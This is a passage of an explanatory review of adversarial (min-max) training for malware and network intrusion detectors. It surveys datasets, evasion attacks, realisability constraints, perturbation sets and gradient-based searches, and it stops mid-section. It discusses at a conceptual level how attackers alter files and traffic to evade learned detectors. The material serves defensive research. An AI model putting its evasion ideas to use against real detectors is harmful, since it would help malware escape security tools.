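# Limits of Robust Optimisation Against Adversarial Examples in Real-Time Malware and Intrusion Detection

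## Learned detectors, evasion and min-max training

Min-max training, also called robust optimisation or adversarial training, is a method for building machine-learning models that keep working when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Researchers have applied it to malware classifiers and network intrusion detection systems, whose inputs attackers have good reason to disguise. Throughout training, the defender repeatedly searches for the disguise that most increases the model's error and trains the model on the disguised input. The method became popular in image recognition, but files and network traffic differ from images in ways that affect how well it works.

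### How a detector reaches a decision

A malware classifier works on a list of numbers, known as features, computed from a file. For example, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 3.2 million files gathered between September 2023 and December 2024, and describes the software that turns each file into 2,568 features without running it. Some features record the file's size and how often each byte value occurs. Others come from the header of a Windows program (the block that tells the operating system how to load it), from its digital signature, and from a search for 76 text patterns that hint at what the program does. A further 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file, because packed or modified malware often fails to parse cleanly.

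The model combines the features into a single score, and the detector flags every file whose score reaches a threshold the defender sets. The model learns this scoring from labelled files. Joyce and colleagues took their files from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products over each uploaded file. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12, because a deployed detector has to classify files newer than its training data.

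Lowering a detector's threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The model released with EMBER2024, an ensemble of decision trees, detects 94.48% of the malware in the test set when its threshold is set so that 1% of benign files raise an alarm, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). The model does much worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first.

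A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic at a point in the network, so it doesn't have to run on each machine it protects. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes two basic designs. Signature-based systems match traffic against known attacks. They raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based systems model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which can expose new attacks but raises more false alarms.

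A learned detector can work like a malware classifier, computing a score from features and comparing it with a threshold. It often scores a flow, meaning the packets that two machines exchange in one connection. Typical features are the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. Many of these features depend on one another. For example, adding packets to a flow also changes its byte count.

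### Evasion attacks and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, an attacker alters a malicious file or network flow so that a deployed detector classifies it as benign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Unlike poisoning, which tampers with the training data, evasion leaves the model unchanged. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute them for neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the model's output.

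Attackers in the field often use cruder methods than optimisation. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. For malware, NIST lists several evasions of commercial products, including one that worked universally against a model from the security company Cylance, but these were demonstrations by researchers. Min-max training therefore prepares a detector for a more capable opponent than most of the documented ones. That is a sensible precaution, but defenders may spend resources on protection against attacks that few people have yet mounted.

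Attacks on detectors take place either in the problem space, which contains the real objects (programs, documents, packet sequences), or in the feature space, which contains the numeric vectors that the model receives. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between the two as a mapping from each object z to a vector x. The mapping hardly matters for images, because the pixels are both the object and the input, and any change to the numbers gives another valid picture. For programs, however, the mapping has no inverse, so a researcher can write down a vector that the model would classify as benign and then find that no working program produces it. The mapping has no gradient either, so the attacker cannot directly trace a useful change in the vector back to a change in the code. One edit to a program,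 such as an extra block of data, also changes the file size, the byte counts and several header fields together.

A realisable example is an adversarial example that corresponds to a working program or valid traffic and still does its harm. Only realisable examples threaten a deployed detector. Much research nevertheless studies attacks and defences in feature space, where the computation is far easier.

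Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and observe the results, which may be scores or only verdicts. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know, for instance, which features the detector uses but not its parameters.

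The most important factor in judging a defence is whether the attack used to test it was adaptive, meaning designed with that defence in mind. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. For this reason, researchers often treat white-box attacks, in which the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system, as the hardest possible test. However, Bostani and colleagues list the assumption that perfect knowledge always gives the worst case as a common error in malware evaluation.

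### Planning for the worst case, from Wald to neural networks

The idea behind min-max training is much older than learned detectors. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered a statistician who must pick a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has a risk, or expected loss, that depends on that state. Wald's minimax solution is the rule whose largest risk across all possible states is smallest. Suppose one rule has a risk of 1 in fair conditions and 8 in foul ones, while another has a risk of 5 in both. The minimax choice is the second, even though the first has a lower average risk if the two conditions are equally likely.

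Wald had outlined the theory in 1939 and by 1945 had connected it to game theory, with the statistician playing against Nature. He conceded that Nature hardly wishes anyone harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as though it did. In malware detection the opponent really is trying to raise the defender's losses, so worst-case reasoning suits it better than most of the problems Wald had in mind.

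Engineers came to the same idea by working on design problems with uncertain data. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) credits the first steps to Soyster in 1973 and dates robust optimisation as a separate field to the late 1990s. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) assumed that the designer knows only that the data lie in a given set, the uncertainty set. They replaced each design problem with its "robust counterpart", the problem of finding the best design that satisfies the constraints for all data in the set.

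One example was a cantilever arm, built from thin bars to carry one particular load as stiffly as possible. A different load, a tenth the size, raised the optimal arm's compliance (how far it gives way under a load) more than 3,000-fold. The robust design was about 0.25% less stiff under the main load but stayed stiff under every small load in the set.

Such fragility was fairly common. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) took 90 standard test problems in linear programming and randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by 0.01%. In 13 of them, the supposedly optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than half of its required value. This closely resembles a classifier failing after a tiny change to its input.

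Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also named two major challenges for the method: making the robust problem solvable and specifying a reasonable uncertainty set. Both apply to malware detection, where the first is harder. Their engineering problems had a convex structure that often let them rewrite the robust problem in a form that standard methods solve exactly. A neural network has no such structure, so the defender has to search for the worst case and may miss it.

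*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) gives a rough rule that a larger uncertainty set lowers the chance of failure but worsens the value of the solution, since there are more constraints to satisfy. Robustness worsened the solution very little for the cantilever arm, but the theory does not guarantee the same for a detector.

### The min-max objective

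Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, brought this line of work to deep neural networks. Others had tried versions of the same formula before them, but with weaker, one-step searches. The objective is:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here x is the feature vector of one input and y is its true label, malicious or benign. D is the source of these pairs, and E is the average over D; in practice the defender averages over the training data. The model f has parameters θ, which training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is for the true label. Adding the alteration δ to x gives the altered vector x + δ. The perturbation set S(x) contains the alterations that the defender assumes an attacker can make to this input. Choosing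 this set well for programs and traffic is a separate problem.

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any allowed alteration to an input can cause. Min-max training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of these highest losses over the data. Ordinary training is the special case in which S(x) contains only "no change".

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) represents each program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features it has, and lets the attacker add features but not remove them. With three features, a malicious program at [1,0,0] can stay as it is or become [1,1,0], [1,0,1] or [1,1,1]. Suppose the model gives the original a 95% probability of being malicious, and the three altered versions 80%, 10% and 60%. A common loss, the negative natural logarithm of the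 probability assigned to the true label, is then 0.05 for the original and 0.22, 2.30 and 0.51 for the altered versions. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the original, which is already close to zero, while min-max training reduces the largest of the four losses, 2.30. A program that lacks 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, so min-max training has to search for a high-loss version instead of checking them all.

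Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. The inner search holds the model fixed and looks for a high-loss alteration of each input in a batch. The outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered batch, and the search repeats on the next batch with the updated model. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the outer step reduces the worst-case loss if the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that the loss still falls.

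Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted min-max training to malware by altering only the malicious files in each batch, reasoning that developers of legitimate software do not want a detector to flag it. The objective therefore combines the worst-case loss on malware with the ordinary loss on benign files.

Min-max training searches for new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training. A simpler procedure, one-shot adversarial retraining, often goes by the same name. In one-shot retraining, the defender attacks a finished model, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains once. Those examples were the worst cases for the old model, but retraining changes the parameters, and the new model has its own weak points, which the defender has not searched for.

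The confusion has affected malware research in particular. Al-Dujaili and colleagues observed in 2018 that earlier malware studies had only retrained on adversarial examples, and Bostani and colleagues cite nine studies, some as recent as 2023, that rely on basic retraining. A result from one-shot retraining, good or bad, is weak evidence of how well min-max training works.

### What success would guarantee

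If the worst-case loss is small, no alteration in the perturbation set fools the model. Mądry and colleagues present this as the formula's main attraction because it covers a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought to try. However, the guarantee does not extend to alterations outside that set.

The robustness gained from min-max training does not extend beyond S(x), the set of altered versions of an input x that the defender allows for in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest white-box attack they ran, compared with 98.8% without an attack. Accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the limit. Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes within the limit a defender chose.

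It also relies on the search finding the true maximum. If the search misses the worst allowed change, the measured loss is too low and the model looks safer than it is. The 89.3% is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy under that change.

The loss in the formula is also an average, whereas a detector works by threshold. With the logarithmic loss from the example above and a threshold of 50%, an altered malicious file escapes once its loss exceeds 0.69. Defenders who want few false alarms set a higher threshold, and at 95% a file escapes once its loss exceeds 0.051. If training has brought the average worst-case loss on malware down to 0.01, the share of malicious files that can escape is at most 0.01 divided by the loss at the threshold, which is 1.4% in the first case and nearly 20% in the second. The same training result therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the defender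 will accept fewer false alarms.

Finally, the average is taken over data like the training data. Malware and ordinary software both change over time, and this drift gradually makes any trained model outdated. In the 12 test weeks of EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues found 75 malware families, with ten or more files each, that had not appeared in the 52 training weeks. A low worst-case loss on last year's families does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

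### Measures of robustness, and two meanings of real time

The attack success rate is the share of attacked malicious inputs that the detector classifies as benign. Robust accuracy is the share that it still detects. The two add up to 100% when they cover the same inputs, but researchers do not always count the same inputs, and figures from different studies are comparable only when they do. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attacker then disguises 45 of the 90. The attack success rate is 50% if only the files caught at first count, but 55% if all 100 count.

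Neither measure accounts for benign inputs, so a detector that flags everything has a robust accuracy of 100% but is useless. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong search could indeed collapse into giving the same answer for every input. Security work therefore also needs the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches when its threshold lets a set share of benign ones, often 0.1%, raise an alarm. The false positive rate has to be low because benign inputs are so numerous. An organisation that scans a million benign files a day gets 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%, and still gets 1,000 at 0.1%.

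"Real time" covers two demands on a detector. Decision time is how long the detector takes to judge one input. A malware classifier should finish before the user opens the file, and an intrusion detector has to keep up with the traffic. Update time is how long the defender takes to deploy a retrained model after something has changed.

Min-max training need not affect decision time. The inner search happens only during training, and a hardened model does the same arithmetic per input as an ordinary model of the same size. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, and larger networks are generally slower to run.

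Updates take longer because every training step now contains a search. A few extra hours of computation matter little to a defender who labels benign files as Joyce and colleagues did, since they must wait at least 30 days for the re-scan before training can begin. But for a defender who gets reliable labels within the day, the search may well be the slowest part of the update.

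## Choosing which attacker changes to train against

Min-max training prepares a detector only for the changes in the perturbation set S(x). For images, researchers usually define this set by distance, so the attacker may change the numbers in any way that keeps the new vector close to the old one. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each feature, an ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes, and an ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Mądry and colleagues' limit of 0.3 per pixel was an ℓ∞ limit.

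Numerical distance suits images because a change too small to notice leaves the picture showing the same thing. Malware must still run and do its harm after it is changed, and distance is a poor guide to whether it will, as Tong, Li and colleagues point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). An attacker can insert thousands of instructions that do nothing, which moves the feature vector a long way but leaves the malware working. Removing one JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF barely moves the vector but can disable the attack, and changing one byte of a machine instruction can crash a program.

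### Four constraints on a real alteration

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) replaced distance with four constraints that an attack on real objects must satisfy.

- **Available transformations** are the edits that the attacker can carry out automatically. Many attackers only add code, because removing it might break the malware.
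- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still behaves as the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues require both versions to pass the same suite of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that an analyst who inspects the object would take it for an ordinary one. Checking this often needs a person.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the alteration survives any cleaning that happens before the model sees the input. For example, an attacker can add permissions to an Android app that it never uses, but a simple tool can find and delete them.

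A defender who already deletes unused permissions has no need to train against them, so preprocessing can shrink the perturbation set at little cost.

The constraints also have a consequence for the feature vector. Suppose an attacker wants to add one system call because the model associates it with benign software. The call needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on, and these change other features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features. If φ is the mapping from objects to vectors, T the sequence of edits, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the model receives:

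$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the same added code can produce different side effects in different programs. Neither the attacker nor the defender can generally calculate them in advance. Nobody can write down the ideal perturbation set for a program z, which would contain the vector φ(T(z)) − φ(z) for every T that satisfies all four constraints.

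Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a working attack on a program can exist only if some vector within the feature-space rules fools the model. A defender can therefore stop all real attacks by making the model resist every vector in a set that includes all the real alterations, even if most vectors in the set correspond to no program. For the same reason, finding a vector that fools the model does not prove that a working attack exists.

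Attacks remain practical under these constraints. On a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from benign apps into malicious ones and evaded both a well-known linear classifier and a hardened version of it. Generating each adversarial app took a few minutes on average.

### The same constraints in network traffic

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the rules that network traffic must follow in NSL-KDD, a standard dataset of labelled connections. If a connection uses TCP, its service must be one that runs over TCP, such as SSH or SMTP, and its status flag must be one that TCP allows. For the model's input, Grini and colleagues encoded the protocol as three binary features, exactly one of which must be 1.

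Other rules are arithmetic. If the features include the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes, the total must equal the product of the other two. Packets also have a minimum size. Attackers can lengthen a flow by delaying their own packets, but they cannot make the other machine reply sooner.

*Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) requires an altered flow to be valid under the network's rules and also coherent with the type of attack. Slowloris, for example, ties up a web server by holding many connections open with slow, unfinished requests. A record altered to show short connections may still be valid traffic, but it no longer describes Slowloris.

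Standard attacks from image research often break these rules. Grini and colleagues ran seven of them against a small neural network and found that up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) reported a similar maximum of 82% across intrusion and phishing data. When Grini and colleagues discarded the invalid examples, the harm to the classifier fell by between 52% and almost 100% for most attacks.

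That drop makes detectors look safer than they are. Grini and colleagues filtered the examples after the attack had finished, so the attack never searched for valid ones. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes an attack that applies the constraints during the search, and it succeeded on most of the inputs tried. Defenders should use that kind of attack to test how exposed an intrusion detector is.

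### How one set can be both too narrow and too wide

Suppose an infected computer opens 10 connections to its controller and sends 600 bytes over each, 6,000 in total. The detector receives these numbers as the vector (10, 600, 6,000). The defender trains against small changes to this vector, letting each feature change by up to 10%.

The attacker pads every message to 1,200 bytes, which gives (10, 1,200, 12,000). The botnet still works, but this vector lies far outside the set. The set does contain (10, 600, 6,600), which no traffic can produce because 10 messages averaging 600 bytes total 6,000 bytes.

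Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 on the padded traffic and 1.2 on the impossible vector, and that no possible traffic inside the set has a loss above 0.3. Training then uses the impossible vector and never uses the padded traffic, which is the real threat but lies outside the set.

A set of attacker changes that is too narrow leaves out real attacks, and robust accuracy measured within the set does not account for them. If the set is too wide, the protection still holds if training succeeds, because the worst case over the whole set is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it. But the model must then classify a larger region around each malicious input as malicious, and some benign inputs may fall into that region and raise false alarms.

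### Fitting the set to the features

One remedy is to keep a distance limit but measure distance differently. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used the set:

$$S(x) = \{\delta : \lVert W\delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here ε is the limit and W is a matrix of weights. If W weights each feature separately, the larger a feature's weight, the less it can change. W can also reflect correlations, so that features which normally rise together use up less of the limit when they do. In the botnet example, doubling both the bytes per connection and the total would then use up less of the limit than changes of the same size in opposite directions.

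Erdemir and colleagues trained networks on an older release of the EMBER data, with 2,381 features, and tested them on 9,000 adversarial examples built from real Windows malware. The attacks added bytes to the files, which changed only three groups of features. At the same average size of change, every version with unequal weights detected more of the examples than the version with equal weights.

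The set that allowed changes only in those three groups served as the best case, but a defender would have to know the attack beforehand to choose it. A set based on correlations among benign files came closest to it in all but one setting, and the defender can compute those correlations from the training data. But correlations are only tendencies, so this set still contains impossible vectors.

Tong and colleagues looked for what they called conserved features in PDF malware, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. An example is the path in a PDF's structure that leads to a script that runs when the file opens. Ordinary statistical feature selection does not find conserved features, because benign files may have them too.

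To measure how much such details matter, they compared two ways of hardening a detector. One used an attack that needed little computation because it changed the feature vector directly. The other used EvadeML, which edits real PDFs and runs them in an isolated test machine to check that they still do harm. In both cases they attacked the detector, added the successful examples to the training data, retrained, and repeated, which is closer to min-max training than a single round of adversarial retraining is. They then ran EvadeML against both retrained detectors, starting from 100 malicious PDFs.

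SL2013, a detector that uses the document's structure, started with a robust accuracy of 16%. This rose to 62% after training against the lower-compute attack and 96% after training against EvadeML. For its successor, Hidost, the figures were 2%, 70% and 98%. But for a version of PDFRate, which uses the document's content and metadata, training against the lower-compute attack raised robust accuracy from 2% to 100%, slightly above the 96% from EvadeML. That training also made the detector catch noticeably less ordinary malware at low false positive rates.

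Keeping the conserved features fixed during training made the low-compute method effective for the structure-based detectors as well. A defender may therefore need to know only the few things attackers cannot do, rather than have a full description of what they can.

### When cheap, unrealisable examples are good enough

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question for text classification, botnet detection and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. In each field, they hardened one copy of a model with examples from an attack that needs little compute and ignores the field's constraints, and another copy with the same number of examples from an attack that respects them. They then measured both copies' robust accuracy against the attack that respects the constraints.

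| Task | Attack in the test | No hardening | Hardened with cheap examples | Hardened with realisable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
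| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the text case, the attack that takes less compute swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", whereas TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Training on misspellings gave between an eighth and a third as much improvement as training on TextFooler's examples, and training for up to 20 passes over the data instead of five did not close the gap. Training on TextFooler's examples also helped against a different synonym attack.

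The botnet case had the opposite result. The attack that needed less computation was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result exceeds a distance limit, moves it back within that limit. FENCE also follows the gradient, but it updates dependent features together. None of the PGD examples satisfied the traffic constraints, yet training on them gave complete protection against FENCE. Both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic.

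Robust accuracy of 100% is of little use on Rbot, because the detector separated the two classes badly even before hardening. It ranked a malicious input above a benign one only 63.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Neris result is more convincing because the detector started at 97.5% and PGD training barely lowered that figure.

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with 24,222 features. Training on PGD examples improved robust accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Examples from an attack that preserved known dependencies between features did no better, so satisfying some of the constraints was not enough. Training on examples from AIMED, which edits the program file itself and checks that it still works, improved robust accuracy by 19 points. Raising the number of examples that took little compute to generate from 1,500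 to 6,000 made no visible difference.

AIMED needed 45.3 seconds per example and PGD needed 0.002, so 1,500 examples would take nearly 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. In the botnet case, FENCE was only about eight times slower than PGD. Using PGD therefore saved far less time there than it did for malware, where training against it barely helped.

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between changes that take little compute and realisable ones was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but 0.39 for malware. They measured size relative to the distance from the original input to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker was aiming for. AIMED's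 changes averaged 42 times that distance and PGD's 0.02 times. A few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average, but malware can evidently change a great deal in feature space and still work.

Examples that took little compute to generate therefore helped when they changed the same features as the attack, in the same direction and by a similar amount. In the text case, the misspelled examples matched TextFooler's in direction and size, but they were clustered together and missed many of the areas that TextFooler's examples reached.

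This explanation is plausible but rests on three cases that differ in other ways. The botnet detectors had proper min-max training, whereas the malware detector had a single round of adversarial retraining on PGD examples that Dyrmishi and colleagues had crafted against a separate neural network. These examples may have failed because the changes were tiny or because one round of retraining is weak, rather than because the examples were unrealisable. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples do not help in small numbers, no budget will make them help. That conclusion is too strong. Bostani and colleagues later found that realisable examples help on Android only under some conditions, but they also saw gains from adding more examples.

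### Covering several kinds of change at once

Attackers can usually alter a file in several ways, so a defender would like to train against all of them. Most research on doing so uses images, and the results are discouraging. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resisting one kind of change can rule out resisting another.

Their proof uses an artificial task with one strong feature, which usually matches the correct label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with it. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can reverse the weak correlations, so the model has to rely on the strong feature. If the attacker can instead change one feature a lot, they can reverse the strong one, and the model has to rely on the weak ones. No classifier can average below 50% error across the two attacks, so none does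 better than guessing.

The conflict between the two kinds of robustness is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes was 71.0% accurate under such changes, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes for each image. Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on whichever attack was more damaging for each image, and accuracy against the same choice rose to 61.1%. It could have reached 66.2% if there were no conflict.

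Training against both kinds of change separately leaves out attacks that combine them. A network for reading digits kept 83.8% accuracy when the attacker could either add noise or rotate and shift the image, but only 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Malware authors can easily combine changes by appending data, adding imports and editing the header of the same file. The perturbation set should therefore include combinations, which makes it much larger. Even without them, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, because each needs its own inner search.

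Newer image research has not solved the problem. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten published robust models lost an average of 12.3 percentage points of robustness when tested under several distance limits instead of ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points when only the worst limit was counted. The method in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) beat two earlier ones on a 100-class image set, but it classified only 39.65% of images correctly under all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, compared with 73.58% without an attack.

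*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which covers 21 attacks, reports that training against distance-limited changes helps against most attacks that alter an image's meaningful properties, but training against most of those attacks tends to weaken resistance to distance-limited changes. A defender may therefore do better to train against a broad, abstract set of changes than against a collection of specific attacks.

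Tong and colleagues found something similar for PDF malware when they tested detectors hardened with EvadeML alone against other attacks, such as making a malicious file imitate a benign one or hiding malicious code in a benign file. These detectors were fragile, while detectors hardened in feature space, with conserved features kept fixed, resisted all the attacks well. Training on realisable examples from a single attack can therefore cover too narrow a set of attacker changes.

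### Inputs far from the training data

Even an ideal perturbation set covers only the area around each training input. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied inputs further away, again using images. They measured the average distance from each test image to the five nearest training images in a neural network's representation. Attacks on min-max-trained networks succeeded more often as this distance grew.

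They then deliberately moved images away from the training data by multiplying every pixel value in a set of handwritten digits by 0.9, which slightly lowered the contrast. The network's accuracy stayed at about 98%, but the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 75.2%.

Part of that jump arises because lower contrast makes a change of the same size relatively larger. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the attacker's limit in proportion, the success rate was only 15.2%. Adding a faint grey background as well raised it to 82.5% under the reduced limit, so the weakness is real. The altered images' distances from the training data hardly changed, so the defender could not reliably use distance to detect them.

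Bostani and colleagues apply the same reasoning to malware, where drift keeps producing such inputs. A detector may recognise a new family, so its accuracy will look fine, but small changes to those files could still let them evade it.

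## Searching for the worst case and what the search costs

Once the defender has chosen a perturbation set, min-max training has to search it for the worst-case change to each malicious input in every batch. This search takes up nearly all of the method's extra computing time, and a poor search can leave the model vulnerable to changes within the set.

### One training step

In each training step, Al-Dujaili and colleagues took a batch of 16 programs, replaced the malicious ones with the highest-loss versions the search found, and adjusted the model's weights once.

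A detector with four features can show how this can go wrong. Its weights are 2, 1, −1.5 and −2, and its bias is −0.5. A program's score is the bias plus the weights of the features it has, and the detector labels the program malicious if the score is positive. A piece of malware has the first two features, and its author can add the other two but cannot remove any. The logistic loss on malware is ln(1 + e^(−score)).

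| Features added | Score | Verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Malicious | 0.08 |
| Third | 1.0 | Malicious | 0.31 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | Malicious | 0.47 |
| Third and fourth | −1.0 | Benign | 1.31 |

If the search tries only single additions, it returns the version with the fourth feature, which has a loss of 0.47, and the detector catches every version tried. The search misses the true worst case, which has a loss of 1.31 and evades detection.

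Updating the weights on the version that the search returned, with a learning rate of 0.2, lowers the loss on that version to 0.37. The worst-case loss is still 1.10 and the malware still gets through, so low loss against one addition doesn't guarantee low loss against two. The same update on the true worst case would have lowered the worst-case loss to 0.84. The weaker search also leaves the third feature's weight unchanged, because the version it returned doesn't have that feature.

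A real detector has far too many combinations to check them all. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, describe each Android app by 10,000 binary features. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to add ten of those features, and checking a billion a second would take almost 10¹⁷ years for one app. Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, classify programs by the names of the files they touch. They estimate about 256 to the power nl options for n names with an average length of l characters. For ten names of 20 characters, that number has 482 digits.

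The ten worst additions are easy to find for a linear detector, because they are the absent features with the ten most negative weights. In a neural network, the effect of one addition depends on the others, so two features that don't hide the malware alone may hide it together. The search can therefore only be approximate, and the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Danskin's theorem

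It isn't obvious that updating the weights on the worst version is the right thing to do. When the weights change, a different version may become the worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, deals with this. Write the worst-case loss on one input as F(θ), the maximum of L(θ, δ) over the allowed alterations δ. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives the theorem in its exact form. If the weights move in direction γ, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

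$$D_\gamma F(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle \gamma, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta)\rangle$$

Here S*(θ) is the set of alterations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, the formula reduces to ∇F(θ) = ∇L(θ, δ*). The defender can then compute the correct gradient for one small step by treating the worst alteration as fixed.

This fails if the search returns some other alteration. The loss on that alteration is never higher than F, so lowering it may not lower F. In the four-feature example, F fell by less than half as much as it would have with an update on the true worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness (2023)* points out that practitioners usually stop the search early, and that a clearly suboptimal result can mislead the weight update. Galovic and colleagues concede that, for their malware classifier, they cannot guarantee that the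 search finds an exact maximum or that the maximum is unique. Their argument that a stronger search still gives a better approximation of the gradient is reasonable but is not a proof.

Even a search that always finds a worst-case alteration can mislead training when several alterations tie for the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that an update based on one of these alterations can raise the worst-case loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues had assumed that any of them would lower it. In the counterexample that Cevher presents, the model has one parameter θ, the loss is θδ, and δ can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ gives the same loss. If the search returns δ = 1 there, the gradient is 1, so training reduces θ and the worst-case loss rises,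 however small the step.

Near-ties between maxima are common in practice. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found maxima that were far apart but had almost the same loss. These near-ties seem to do limited harm in practice. Latorre and colleagues devised an update based on the full theorem, and it improved robustness faster early in training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. But the usual method still did better on networks with standard components, and the researchers could not explain why.

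### Following the gradient

Most searches use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes it once and moves every feature by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This finds the true maximum under an ℓ∞ limit if the loss is linear within the limit. A neural network's loss usually bends, so PGD takes K smaller steps of size α instead, with a projection Π that keeps the input within the set:

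$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

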